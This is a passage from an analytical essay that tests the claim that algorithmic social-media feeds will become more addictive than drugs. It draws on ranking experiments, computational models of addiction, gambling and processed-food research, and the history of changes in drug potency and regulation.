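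Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked timeline. But ranked tweets were rated only 0.06 standard deviations higher than chronological ones, and ranked political tweets were rated 0.18 lower than chronological political ones. If time spent were a good guide to what people want, the ranked tweets should have scored much higher. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a ranked tweet would be rated above a chronological one about 52 times in 100, and a ranked political tweet above a chronological political one about 45 times in 100.

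The ranking had a much larger effect on emotion. Participants judged the writers of ranked tweets to be 0.47 standard deviations angrier, and 0.75 angrier for political tweets. They also felt angrier, and somewhat happier, after reading the ranked tweets. This is probably the best evidence here for the drift argument's fifth premise, because the ranking selected noticeably stronger material, but people hardly preferred it to what they would have seen otherwise.

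The study's evidence is about tweets people did not want, and it doesn't show that they could not stop reading them. Someone who dislikes the angry posts in her feed may close the app sooner. The study also covered only the top of each timeline, its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and X has since replaced the ranking system.

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's twenty or so tweets by that person's own answers and kept the top ten. The selected tweets were less angry, less partisan and happier. But most of the drop in hostility came from removing tweets by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A feed that follows people's stated wishes can therefore still be partisan, and isn't necessarily good for anyone else.

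### Training on what people say

Companies can reply that they already train on more than engagement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) drew on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, five of which were already using surveys about individual items in their ranking.

The platform asks a small random sample of users a question such as whether a post was worth their time. Engineers train a model to predict the answers, use it to estimate how everyone else would have answered, and add the estimate to the ranking score with its own weight.

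Random sampling has an advantage over likes and comments, most of which come from a small share of users. But the predictions are poor. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual survey answers. By the selection formula used earlier for the falling loss, if a thousand items were ranked purely by such predictions, the top item would be about 0.65 standard deviations above average in stated value, compared with 3.24 if the predictions were perfect. That would be a real gain, but in practice the survey term competes with engagement terms that engineers can estimate from far more data.

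The wording of survey questions also matters. "Worth your time" is a low standard, and people rarely answer below 4 on five-point scales. YouTube has used a scale with mostly superlative options, up to "absolutely outstanding", to get people to distinguish good videos from very good ones.

These signals change what people see. Facebook documents describe an experiment in which engineers trained a model on clicks on the small X that hides a post, then used the model in ranking. "Worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content became 8–10% less common. Satisfaction with the platform as a whole is much harder to shift. Facebook's 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions" raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%, and most ranking changes affect it too little for a test to detect.

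A platform also can't simply rank by what people say is good for them. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) gives each item two values for a user: its lasting worth ("enrichment") and its immediate appeal ("temptation"). The user chooses by a weighted mix of the two, so she may pass over something she considers worthwhile, as when one of the three researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD and returned it unwatched four months later.

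Suppose that worth counts for 30% of a viewer's choice and temptation for 70%. A documentary with a worth of 10 and a temptation of 2 scores 4.4. A rival app with a worth of 1 and a temptation of 6 scores 4.5, so a platform that offers only the documentary loses her to the rival. A comedy clip with a worth of 4 and a temptation of 7 scores 6.1. If the platform offers the clip, she chooses it over the rival app and is better off, because it has more worth. The best feed for her therefore contains some temptation, and how much depends on what she would otherwise be doing. If she should be revising for an exam, it may be best to recommend nothing, though few companies will do that.

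Anwar and colleagues propose separating the two values by comparing people's ratings with their choices. Their method did better than the alternatives in simulations and on a set of film ratings. They assume that people give more weight to lasting worth when they rate something than when they choose it. They say the method suits YouTube or Netflix, where people pick what to watch, better than feeds where seeing an item and consuming it are nearly the same.

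### Training on whether people come back

The other signal companies cite is retention, meaning how often people return. It provides information that session length doesn't. Suppose the value of the alternatives for the viewer in the first table varies from day to day, with W equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.5. She opens the app only on days when it will leave her better off.

| p | Days on which she opens the app | Items per visit | Items per day, on average | Net benefit per day, on average |
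|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 91% | 11 | 10 | 6.8 |
| 5/6 | 67% | 15 | 10 | 5.0 |
| 0.9 | 53% | 19 | 10 | 3.9 |

A team that judged the feed by session length would choose the last row, and a team that counted daily visitors would choose the first, which is also the best for her. (Her total viewing stays at ten items a day only because W is spread so evenly.)

Real companies have seen something similar. Cunningham and colleagues describe a long Facebook test in which some users got a feed whose ranking formula had fewer terms demoting clickbait and other low-quality posts. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was rising. Workshop participants generally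 believed that many measures of quality, when used in ranking, improve long-run retention. The usual launch test of one or two weeks is too short to show these delayed effects.

Unlike the viewer in the table, real users form habits. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, people who used their apps less for three weeks went on using them less afterwards. Spending an extra hour on a feed today presumably also increases use tomorrow, whether or not the person is glad of it. High retention can therefore reflect compulsion, as it does when a smoker buys a packet every morning. Training on return visits should discourage content that annoys people or wastes their time, but it could reward content that builds a compulsive habit.

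Surveys about single items have a different gap, because they don't detect regret about staying too long. A viewer who wanted ten videos and watched fifteen may regret staying but have nothing against the last five videos, which she would have rated as highly as the others if she had seen them the next day. To detect that regret, a company has to ask about the whole session or how long she had meant to stay. Some platforms do run surveys about whole sessions, but the questions in the YouTube example that Cunningham and colleagues reproduce are about clickbait, spoilers and celebrities, not time.

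Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing people's satisfaction after a session with its length. In the first table's example, when p is 0.5, longer sessions are better for the viewer, apart from the very shortest. When p is 0.9 and she comes anyway, each further item lowers her expected benefit by a quarter of a point, because half of the extra viewing is unwanted. With a few thousand honest answers about satisfaction, a company could see which pattern its feed resembles. But Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimising unwanted time. A person who never opens the app has none, and in the example where funnier videos were also harder to stop watching, the viewer did best with a feed that kept her for one item too many.

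## How a drug takes hold and how a feed does

A person can become more addicted to a drug even if its chemistry does not change, because each dose changes them. The argument's last premise, which contrasts a feed that engineers keep improving with a drug that stays the same, leaves this out. The comparison therefore has to cover what repeated use does to people as well as what sellers do to the product.

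### Learning from surprise

Several theories of addiction start from reward prediction error, the difference between the reward a person receives and the reward she expected. The neuroscientist A. David Redish (2021) explains it with a soda machine in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*. If a buyer pays for one can and gets two, the error is positive and she becomes keener to use that machine. If she gets nothing, the error is negative and she becomes less keen. If she gets the one can she expected, the error is zero. She still enjoys the drink, but she learns nothing from it, so she is as keen as before.

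A simple version of the rule is

error = reward − learned value

new learned value = old learned value + 0.1 × error

where 0.1 is the learning rate. A reward of 1 produces an error of 1 the first time and raises the learned value from 0 to 0.1. The next error is 0.9, which raises the value to 0.19. After fifty rewards the value is 0.99 and there is almost no error left.

In the early 1990s Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues found that dopamine cells in animals' brains signal something much like this error. The cells fired in a burst when a reward was unexpected, but not when a cue had predicted it. With training, the burst moved from the reward to the cue.

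### An error that expectation cannot cancel

Addictive drugs raise dopamine by chemical means, cocaine directly and nicotine and heroin indirectly. In 2004 Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, worked out what would happen if the brain treated this extra dopamine as a prediction error. Leaving out delays, his rule is

error = reward − learned value + D, but never less than D

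where D is the drug's own surge. However much the user expects from the drug, the error can't fall to zero.

Suppose a drug gives an ordinary reward of 1 and a surge of 0.1. Its learned value passes 1 at the 23rd dose, and from then on every dose adds another 0.01, without end. Redish himself thought endless growth highly unlikely, because the body adapts. He also simulated a version in which dopamine's effect weakens by 1% with each dose, and there the learned values stayed finite. With the numbers of this example, the rules give these learned values:

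| Times taken | Ordinary reward | Drug | Drug, with dopamine's effect fading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.77 | 1.30 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 10.77 | 1.67 |

The drug is chemically the same at the thousandth dose as at the first, but its pull on the user has grown a great deal, even where that growth levels off. The contrast between static drugs and evolving feeds does not account for this growth.

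The user in the model still responds to prices and better alternatives, but less so as the drug's learned value grows. Redish suggested that this may be why treatments that give people vouchers for staying off cocaine work, but only partly.

### How the model fared in experiments

Once an animal has learned that a tone predicts food, it learns little about a light that later comes on with the tone, because the food no longer surprises it. This effect is called blocking. According to the model, a drug that always produced a prediction error should prevent blocking, so the animal should learn about the light too. Panlilio and colleagues tested this with cocaine in 2007 and found that blocking still occurred.

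Another test counted against the model. Marks and colleagues trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then took one lever away and reduced the dose from the other. If every dose adds value, even the smaller doses should have made the remaining lever more attractive. The rats pressed it less, as they would if the drug had fallen short of what they expected.

The model may still be partly right for a minority of users. In Redish's account of a 2014 experiment by Jaffe and colleagues, all the rats showed normal blocking with food, and most also showed it with nicotine. The rats that responded most strongly to nicotine did not show blocking with it, which is what the model had predicted. Most animals that give themselves drugs in experiments also take less when the drug becomes harder to get. Only a small proportion, similar to the proportion of human users who become addicted,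 will keep working for it almost however hard that is. The error that expectation can't cancel might occur only in those animals.

In *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids*, Lehmann, Miller and colleagues (2025) tested the model more directly by measuring how dopamine cells responded to cues. They taught male rats that one tone meant sugar and another meant remifentanil, a fast-acting opioid. According to the model, a cell's response to the opioid tone should outgrow its response to the sugar tone. In the 21 cells they compared, the two responses were about equal, even though the rats would work harder for the opioid. But cells in opioid-exposed rats responded more strongly than cells in other rats to the sugar tone, and even to a tone that meant nothing. The opioid seems to have made the cells more reactive to cues in general.

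Later theories no longer explain addiction by a single faulty signal. *Addiction as vulnerabilities in the decision process* (Redish, Jensen and Johnson, 2008) describes it as a family of failures in the systems people use to make decisions. For example, someone may take a drug out of habit, because she cares little about next year, or because she wrongly believes that smoking won't harm her. In the model presented in *Drug-dominated dopamine circuits spiral addicts down to a cognitive/behavioral conflict* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2012), the drug gradually biases low-level habits toward drug-taking, while the value the user consciously puts on it stays low. That would fit people who sincerely want to quit but keep using the drug.

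### What a feed would have to do to match it

A video reaches the brain through the eyes and ears, and the viewer can learn what to expect from it. If the next video is exactly as good as she expected, the prediction error is zero. She may well keep watching, just as people keep using a reliable soda machine, but watching will not make the feed more attractive to her.

To match the drug's gain of 0.01 per dose, every video would have to be 0.1 more rewarding than she expects. If she starts with a learned value of 1, the thousandth video would have to be about ten times as rewarding as the first. At three videos a minute, she would reach it in under six hours, and no feed improves that fast. On this account, a drug can gain a stronger hold at a constant dose, while a feed can do so only by being better than she has come to expect.

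A feed can keep surprising its user if its items vary. Rats respond more strongly to a cue that brings food unpredictably than to one that always brings it, and the difference can persist after the uncertainty ends, according to a review by Heck, Quertemont and Anselme (2026), in *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*. Cues with uncertain payoffs also distract people more than cues with certain ones, even when the distraction makes them do worse at a task. One explanation is that an unpredictable reward keeps signalling that there is more to learn, which keeps dopamine high. Heck and colleagues suggest that the dopamine surges from addictive drugs may imitate this effect.

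A feed resembles Redish's drug in that the surprises never stop, but its learned value doesn't keep climbing. Suppose one video in four is worth 4 to the viewer and the others are worth nothing, so that the average is 1. Her learned value will settle around 1. From there, a good video produces an error of 3 and raises the value by 0.3, while each dull one lowers it by 0.1, so three dull videos cancel one good one.

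People may learn less from disappointments than from pleasant surprises. Redish noted that dopamine cells respond far less to a missing reward than to an unexpected one. If the viewer learned half as much from a dull video as she would under the rule, her learned value would settle around 1.6, 60% more than the feed is worth. Unpredictability could therefore give a feed a lasting extra pull, but one of a fixed size.

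A better ranking model also weakens this extra pull. If it removed all the dull videos, the viewer would get a video worth 4 every time. That feed would be more attractive, but it would no longer have the unpredictability of a slot machine.

### Likes and the timing of posts

Direct evidence that people learn from rewards on social media comes mainly from studies of posting. In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) analysed about a million posts by 4,168 people, roughly half of them on Instagram and the rest on forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. They applied a theory of how fast animals press a lever for food. An animal that gets more food per press loses more by waiting, so it should press again sooner. If likes work as rewards, people who get more likes per post should likewise post again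 sooner.

People posted slightly sooner when their recent rate of likes was high. For Instagram users, the model estimated that the next post came about 18% sooner, a difference of around eight hours. On the forums, the difference was between 8% and 18%. A model with reward learning described the timing of posts better than one without it for about 70% of the Instagram users. People varied a lot, and one of the four groups the researchers sorted them into hardly responded to likes.

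Popular users may post more for some other reason, so the researchers also ran an experiment. For 25 minutes, 176 people could post memes as often as they wished, while the researchers controlled how many likes appeared. People waited about 11% longer between posts when each post received 0 to 9 likes than when each received 10 to 19. Those with more Instagram followers responded less to the number of likes, perhaps because they were used to getting them.

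This is good evidence that likes affect how soon people post again. It is much weaker evidence about feeds, because someone who scrolls for two hours may post nothing and receive no likes. Lindström and colleagues also say that their data don't directly show whether heavy use is addictive. Learning from rewards is not enough to show addiction, since a shop assistant who works harder for a bonus does it too.

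### Speed, dose and fit

A drug can act on someone who is uninterested or half asleep. Heroin activates opioid receptors, and nicotine activates receptors for the signalling chemical acetylcholine, regardless of the user's interest. A video has little effect on someone who isn't paying attention.

The next video starts almost as soon as the viewer swipes, which invites comparison with fast-acting drugs. Samaha, Minogianis and Nachar (2011) write in *Cues Paired with either Rapid or Slower Self-Administered Cocaine Injections* that drugs can be more addictive the faster they reach the brain, though nobody knows why. They gave rats cocaine over either 5 or 90 seconds, together with a light, and later let them press a lever for the light alone. The light became similarly rewarding in both groups, so faster delivery doesn't seem to work by making the cues more attractive. It is hard to say whether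 speed should matter for videos without knowing why it matters for drugs.

A drug user raises the dose herself, by taking more or taking it more often. Rats with free access to cocaine tend to keep the amount in their bodies near a steady level, so they press the lever more often when each press delivers less. On a feed, the viewer decides how long to watch, but the ranking model selects what comes next, and the company decides what to train it for. The model can adjust its selection in response to the viewer's last ten seconds, which no dealer can do with a dose. The drift argument is right that this is new, though such adjustments need not make each item more intense.

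Feeds are also more closely tailored to each person than drugs are, though this difference is easy to exaggerate. Drug users look for what suits them too, by choosing among substances, doses and times of day, and a drug can affect people without any data about them. Personalisation probably helps explain why feeds keep so many people coming back, including many who have never been tempted by drugs, but it doesn't show that a feed is as hard for any of them to give up as heroin is for someone addicted to it.

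A feed is free and always at hand on a phone, while most drugs cost money and some carry a risk of arrest. Economists often describe addiction by how little demand falls when the price rises. By that standard, average social media use looks not very addictive. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, use fell by more than a third when people were offered small hourly payments to cut back. Most of them had no serious problem, so the result doesn't show how the heaviest users would respond. It does suggest that feeds take up so much time partly because they are free.

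Drugs and feeds differ greatly in the harm they do to the body. A large enough dose of heroin or alcohol can kill, and smoking damages the lungs over decades. A feed has no lethal dose and harms the body indirectly, for instance through lost sleep. But because a feed doesn't poison its users, there is also less to make them stop. Someone can watch videos for eight hours and do the same the next day, while eight hours of steady drinking would make most people very ill.

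### Tolerance and withdrawal

When a drug floods the brain's receptors, cells become less sensitive to it, and the user needs more for the same effect. Because these adjustments outlast the dose, the user may feel worse after the drug wears off than before ever taking it, and another dose brings relief. Part of this process is learned. Siegel and Ramos, in *Applying Laboratory Research*, describe how cues that have accompanied a drug contribute to tolerance and withdrawal symptoms.

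Habituation to videos resembles drug tolerance, but it is easier to get around by switching to something new. Someone bored with watch-repair videos can turn to cookery videos and enjoy them fully, whereas someone tolerant to heroin gains little by switching to morphine, because both drugs act on the same receptors. Anna Lembke's point about novelty therefore holds much better for videos than for drugs. A viewer tired of one subject need not come to depend on larger amounts of it.

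In *Social media and functional deterioration*, a survey of university students, more than 74% nevertheless reported something they recognised as tolerance, but only about 22% had felt discomfort when they couldn't use social media. With a drug such as heroin, one would expect tolerance and withdrawal to appear together far more often. Students who say they need more may just have found more to watch. About 62% had uninstalled an app at some point, and more than 70% of those later relapsed, but reinstalling an app that one's friends use is not much like returning to a drug.

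Questionnaires can't easily separate these possibilities. The Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale has six questions, covering tolerance, withdrawal, relapse and three other features of addiction. One of them, quoted in *Internet Addiction and Psychological Distress*, asks whether people have become anxious or agitated when banned from social media. A student might well answer yes because she can't see where her friends are meeting. *Ten Myths About the Effect of Social Media Use on Well-Being* points out that people who abstain lose information and support, and may lose touch with groups they belong to offline. They would miss these things even if the app had no addictive features.

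### What happens when people abstain

Experiments in which people give up social media mostly find that they feel slightly better or no different. The meta-analysis *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* describes an earlier review of seven randomised trials, five of which found that cutting down significantly reduced symptoms of depression. Giving up completely didn't reliably work better than using less, and one trial of total abstinence found no benefit. *Am I Happier Without You?* (Liu, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) also describes the research on well-being as mixed.

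*Multimodal perceptual curation for cognitive autonomy in Generation Z decision making* cites one trial in which medical students who took a break had less cortisol, a stress hormone, and another in which adolescents were less sleepy during the day. Withdrawal should instead raise stress, at least at first.

These results are evidence against a strong withdrawal syndrome in the average user, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Participants know whether they have given up social media, and many expect to benefit. A single questionnaire after a week could also miss symptoms that lasted only the first two days. A trial of ordinary users may include too few people with problematic use to show what happens to them, just as a trial of people who drink a glass of wine with dinner would reveal little about alcohol withdrawal.

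People had a weaker habit after Allcott and colleagues stopped paying them to cut their use, which is another clue that three weeks of restraint had not built up a craving. If it had, use should have rebounded above its usual level. Drug users have habits too, but many have also adapted physically to the drug.

### Why "dopamine" proves less than it seems to

According to Lindström and colleagues, brain-imaging studies have consistently found that likes and other social rewards engage much the same mechanisms as food and money. In this respect, likes resemble a meal or a pay rise at least as much as they resemble cocaine, so the findings don't prove that social media works like a drug, though people often take them as proof. The scans were also done in laboratories, not during hours of late-night scrolling. If heavy users' brains did differ from other people's, the difference might have been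 there before the heavy use began.

Dopamine is involved in almost everything that animals want. Heck and colleagues report that mice that can't make dopamine will starve next to tasty food, even though they climb and move normally and still prefer sugar when someone helps them eat. Saying that a feed "triggers dopamine" therefore means little more than that people want to look at it.

Dopamine is not a measure of pleasure. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson recorded rats' facial expressions and found that changing dopamine altered how much the rats sought a reward, but not how much they seemed to enjoy it. So someone could plausibly keep scrolling without enjoying it. The finding doesn't show that feeds cause this gap between seeking and enjoyment, which can also arise with other rewards.

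Researchers also disagree about what dopamine signals. When a lever predicts food, some rats approach the lever, while others go straight to the food dish. Both groups learn the link equally well, but the burst of dopamine shifts from the food to the lever only in the rats that approach the lever. If dopamine signalled only prediction error, the burst should shift in both groups. Another theory is that dopamine makes a cue attractive in its own right. *Opposite environmental gating of the experienced utility (‘liking’) and decision utility (‘wanting’)*, a review of heroin and cocaine, argues that even for drugs, theories based on dopamine alone can hardly explain why rats and people value the two so differently.

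### Gambling as a closer comparison

Gambling is a better guide to feeds than heroin, because it is now widely accepted as an addiction and involves no drug. *Disordered gambling*, a review, uses this to challenge Redish's 2004 model, which seems to imply that only drugs can create an addicted state. Cues appear to gain power over gamblers much as they do over drug users. The review also calls the human evidence for the model's drug signal equivocal, so the supposed line between drugs and behaviour is uncertain.

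Redish now accepts that behaviours can be addictive without a drug, since errors in decision-making are enough. Many problem gamblers had a large win in the past, and they tend to explain away their losses or believe they can control chance. *Balancing Benefits and Risks* (Bolis, Livella and colleagues, 2025) describes a small simulation in which overuse of social media arises in a similar way. Simulated users overused it more often when they couldn't see that a healthier state existed. The simulation counts anyone who fails to find the best strategy as addicted, a much looser standard than a doctor would use.

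Feeds, gambling and drugs also share an ordering of rewards and costs. The reward comes at once and the cost later. People tend to discount delayed rewards steeply at first and then more gradually, so that

value now = full value / (1 + k × delay)

where k is how impatient the person is. Suppose an evening of videos is worth 4, a good night's sleep is worth 10 but pays off eight hours later, and k is 0.25 per hour. At bedtime the videos are worth 4 and the sleep 3.3, so she watches. At noon, twelve hours earlier, the videos were worth 1 and the sleep 1.7, so she planned to go to bed. A smoker who means to quit tomorrow is in the same position, and in both cases a limit set in advance can help.

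The analogy with drugs therefore holds best for habits, cues such as notifications, and temptations that are hard to resist only when they are close. Nicotine fits it best. Its direct rewarding effect is relatively weak. In the experiment described in *Nicotine enhances the ability of cues to control behavior* (Leonard, Elam and colleagues, 2025), nicotine made some of the mice work harder for cues associated with sugar, but it didn't make the mice work harder for sugar itself. The analogy fails for overdose, physical dependence, and any hold that grows stronger while the dose stays the same.

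The claim that feeds will become "more addictive than drugs" also requires a common scale of addictiveness, which researchers struggle to find even when comparing two substances in one species. Rats will press a lever more times for cocaine than for sweetened water, yet most choose the water when they can have only one. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* attributes part of this discrepancy to cocaine's stimulant effect, which makes rats press more regardless of how much they value the drug. When the researchers added a ten-minute pause after each reward, the rats worked about as hard for the water as for the cocaine.

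## Whether addictive substances really stay the same

Even if researchers agreed on a scale of addictiveness, a drug would not necessarily keep its place on it. The argument's sixth premise is right that a molecule's action is fixed, but people buy cigarettes and vapes, not pure nicotine, and sellers have changed those products many times. Graham's examples of concentrated drugs also suggest this, and their histories show who made the changes and what guided them.

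### How four kinds of drug changed

Distilling made alcoholic drinks much stronger, but the strength of spirits then stopped rising. Yeast dies when a fermenting drink reaches about 15% alcohol, and most beer is nearer 5%. Distillers got past that limit in the Middle Ages. In England, spirits became an everyday drink after 1690, when Parliament opened distilling to almost anyone who used English grain. By 1743 the English were drinking about two gallons of gin a head each year. Distillers chose what to make by what sold, and cheap gin sold very well. A distiller can make 95% alcohol without much trouble, yet most spirits today are still about 40%, presumably because few people want to drink anything stronger.

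Cigarettes became so addictive mainly because their smoke became easier to inhale. In the nineteenth century, American growers began curing tobacco with heat from flues. This made the smoke mild enough to draw into the lungs, from which nicotine reaches the brain within seconds. Later, manufacturers measured nicotine and adjusted the blend, paper and filter to control how much a smoker got. In 2006 Gladys Kessler, an American federal judge, ruled that the companies had designed cigarettes to create and sustain addiction.

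The measured strength of cigarettes has fallen as well as risen. In smoking-machine tests, the average American cigarette yielded nearly 3 milligrams of nicotine in the mid-1950s and about 1 milligram in the 1990s, though smokers made up much of the difference by puffing harder. Harvard researchers found a rise of about 11% between 1998 and 2005, which Philip Morris attributed to random variation.

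Vapes changed faster. Vapour containing a lot of ordinary nicotine is harsh, so Juul, which launched in 2015, added an acid that turns the nicotine into a salt and makes a strong dose comfortable to inhale. The company's patent describes tests that measured volunteers' heart rates and the nicotine in their blood. The average nicotine concentration of e-cigarettes sold in American shops rose from 2.1% in 2013 to 4.3% in 2018, according to an analysis of sales by Romberg and colleagues. The European Union caps nicotine concentration at about 2%, so Juul sold a weaker version there.

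Growers and buyers both selected for stronger cannabis. Growers bred stronger plants and raised them indoors, and buyers paid more for them. ElSohly and colleagues analysed samples seized by American police and found that THC, the main intoxicant, rose from about 4% in 1995 to about 12% in 2014. This is a relative growth of roughly 6% a year, although some of the rise reflects a change in which kinds of cannabis the police were seizing. Legal shops now print the THC percentage on the label, so buyers can choose by strength.

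Traffickers drove the change in opioids, choosing drugs mostly for their low cost and ease of smuggling. Fentanyl, a painkiller developed around 1960 by the Belgian chemist Paul Janssen's company, is about 50 times as potent as heroin by weight, so a smuggler can carry the same number of doses in a far smaller parcel. It can also be made without harvesting poppies. American deaths involving synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, rose from about 3,100 in 2013 to about 74,000 in 2022. Nitazenes, another family of painkillers from the 1950s, began to appear in street drugs around 2019, and some are several times as potent as fentanyl. Many heroin users did not seek out either drug, and some did not know they were taking them.

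Potency, the strength of effect in a given quantity, is not the same as addictiveness. People can drink less whisky than beer, and dealers dilute fentanyl heavily before selling it. Fentanyl's death toll shows how dangerous dosing mistakes are, not how hard the drug is to give up. Addictiveness probably depends more on changes that let people take in more of a drug, or take it more quickly and comfortably. By that standard, the inhalable cigarette and the nicotine-salt vape are the clearest cases of a legal product becoming more addictive.

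### The iron law of prohibition

Richard Cowan, an American campaigner for legal cannabis, argued in 1986 that tougher enforcement makes drugs more potent, and called this the iron law of prohibition. Stronger drugs take up less space, so they cost less to smuggle per dose. Suppose beer costs $2 a litre and spirits, which hold eight times as much alcohol, cost $20. The alcohol in a litre of beer then costs $2 as beer and $2.50 as spirits. If a ban adds $8 a litre to the cost of smuggling either drink, the same alcohol costs $10 as beer and $3.50 as spirits, so beer goes from slightly cheaper than spirits to nearly three times as expensive.

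American Prohibition (1920–1933) fits this well. The economist Clark Warburton estimated in 1932 that spirits had gone from about 40% of alcohol spending to 70% or more. Beer recovered after repeal. The psychiatrist Joseph Westermeyer reported in 1976 that heroin had spread in Hong Kong, Laos and Thailand after governments there banned opium, which is bulky and has a strong smell.

The law is much less convincing as a general account of why drugs get stronger. Gin and nicotine-salt vapes spread while they were legal. In Washington State, where shops began selling cannabis legally in 2014, Smart and colleagues found that the flower averaged about 20% THC within two years, while extracts with nearly 70% THC took a growing share of sales. The law also doesn't explain the timing of fentanyl well. Heroin had been illegal in the United States for about ninety years before fentanyl displaced it,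 and this happened in some regions long before others. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, gave more weight in 2019 to easier recipes, a large Chinese chemical industry and online ordering.

The narrower claim that penalising bulk favours concentrated products holds up better. Taxing cannabis by weight favours stronger products, as the risk of smuggling does, while taxing it by strength favours weaker ones. Illinois, for example, charges a higher rate on cannabis above 35% THC. Whether a drug becomes stronger or weaker over time therefore depends partly on the law.

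### Slot machines and processed food

Some products, such as gambling machines, fall between drugs and feeds because they act through the senses and companies tune them by watching customers. The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll spent years studying machine gambling in Las Vegas and published her account in 2012. Casinos gave players loyalty cards that recorded how much they bet, how fast they played and when they stopped. Designers used such records to build machines that held people for longer. Many newer machines take bets on dozens of lines at once and pay something back on a large share of spins. The payout is often less than the player staked, but the machine lights up as if she had won.

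Frequent small payouts kept people in their seats better than rare large ones, so the tuning did not simply lead to bigger thrills. Many of Schüll's regular players said they no longer played to win, but to stay in what they called "the machine zone", where nothing else intruded. Users of feeds describe something similar. Hoang, who studies digital consumption at the University of Leicester, interviewed 32 people who considered their use excessive, and some opened an app by reflex before they were fully awake. Because these people volunteered, we can't tell from the interviews how common this is.

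Casinos also tried to tailor the experience to each player. Schüll describes a system at the Harrah's chain that estimated how much each customer could lose before leaving unhappy. When a customer's losses approached that figure, an employee brought her a small gift. The casino was responding to each customer's own behaviour as she played, years before TikTok existed.

The classic method in processed food is the taste panel. Howard Moskowitz, a psychologist who advised food companies, systematically varied a product's ingredients, had people rate each version, and fitted a curve to the ratings. The journalist Michael Moss reports that for a new Dr Pepper flavour in 2004, Moskowitz prepared 61 formulas and ran 3,904 tastings. As sugar increases, the ratings rise to a peak, which Moskowitz called the "bliss point", and then fall, so a company that has found the peak gains nothing by adding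 more. Moss also reports that people tire quickly of very distinctive flavours, so the foods that sell for decades tend to avoid a single dominant taste.

This is a real-world parallel to Miro's feed of videos that were just interesting enough. It is evidence against inferring that a product becomes an ever stronger stimulus because companies optimise it, but it is less reassuring about how much people consume. In a 2019 trial at the US National Institutes of Health, Kevin Hall and colleagues gave 20 adults two weeks of ultra-processed meals and two weeks of minimally processed ones, with the same calories, sugar, fat and fibre on offer. People ate about 500 calories a day more on the ultra-processed diet, although they rated the two as about equally pleasant. A product can evidently lead people to consume more of it without liking it more, and the drift argument's fifth premise requires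 this to be true of feeds.

### The contrast restated

The sixth premise is false as stated, because sellers have repeatedly optimised drugs. A defensible version is that *sellers optimise both drugs and feeds, but a feed changes in hours or days instead of years, is tailored to each user, measures each user's response directly, and can produce the result without anyone intending it*. The timings below are rough.

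| Product | Who selects | Signal | One round of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannabis | Growers and buyers | Price, THC on the label | A growing season or more |
| Street opioids | Traffickers | Cost and risk per dose | Months to years |
| Cigarettes and vapes | Manufacturers | Nicotine tests, sales | Years |
| Processed food | Manufacturers | Taste panels, sales | Months |
| Slot machines | Designers and casinos | Bets and playing time | Months |
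| Feeds | Ranking models and engineers | Each viewer's logged behaviour | Seconds to choose an item, hours or days to retrain |

Feeds change far more often than addictive products, but this is a difference of degree. A thousand changes that each add almost nothing can also alter a product less than Juul's single change to the chemistry of nicotine did. Direct measurement is another difference of degree, because companies had already done it with taste panels and loyalty cards, on fewer people or with fewer signals.

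The lack of intention mostly doesn't distinguish feeds from drugs, because selection by price can also change a drug in ways nobody intended. For example, a trafficker who switches to fentanyl because it fits in an envelope isn't planning to make anyone crave the drug more. With a feed, people no longer make the individual choices, but they still choose the weights and decide which A/B tests to act on.

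Personalisation comes closest to a difference in kind between feeds and addictive substances. Two people who drink vodka from the same batch get the same product and differ only in how they react, whereas two people who open TikTok in the same minute see different feeds, each of which will have changed by the next day. Slot machines could also have been personalised, since casinos can change games from a central server, but the law stopped this. Nevada forbids machines that alter their own payouts according to how much money they have kept, and its rules for server-based games require a machine to be idle for some minutes before anyone changes it.

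Drugs also differ in kind from feeds because they act directly on a person's receptors, whereas a ranking model can change which videos she sees but can't bypass her attention. A seller can change the dose, speed of delivery or mixture, but needs a different molecule to change how the drug acts.

### Testing a product that keeps changing

Fentanyl is the same molecule in every sample, so a chemist can reliably identify it. This consistency lets governments control drugs by listing them, but listing works less well once producers alter the molecule. American authorities listed variants of fentanyl one at a time until 2018, when they temporarily banned the whole class. Congress made the ban permanent in 2025, but it does not cover nitazenes, which have a different structure. Even so, each new compound stays the same long enough for someone to test it.

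American law treats a tobacco product as new if its manufacturer changes the design, ingredients or nicotine after 15 February 2007. New products need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the company must show either that the product is substantially equivalent to an older one or that selling it is appropriate for the protection of public health. Authorisation can take years. Juul applied in 2020, and the FDA refused in 2022, later reopened the case, and authorised the products in July 2025.

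If a regulator applied the same rule at the same pace to a feed that a company retrains daily, the company would have made about 700 new products by the time of the refusal and more than 1,800 by the time of the approval. Most of them would differ very little from the previous day's version, so an old test result would lose value gradually. But nobody can tell whether a change is minor from the numbers inside a ranking model, so someone has to observe how the new version affects people.

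Khraishi and colleagues want governments to control generated video much like a drug, but it would be even harder to list. A drug schedule names specific substances, while a clip that software makes in seconds for one viewer may never appear again. A regulator would have to control the generator or the goal it was trained on.

### The Commission's case against TikTok

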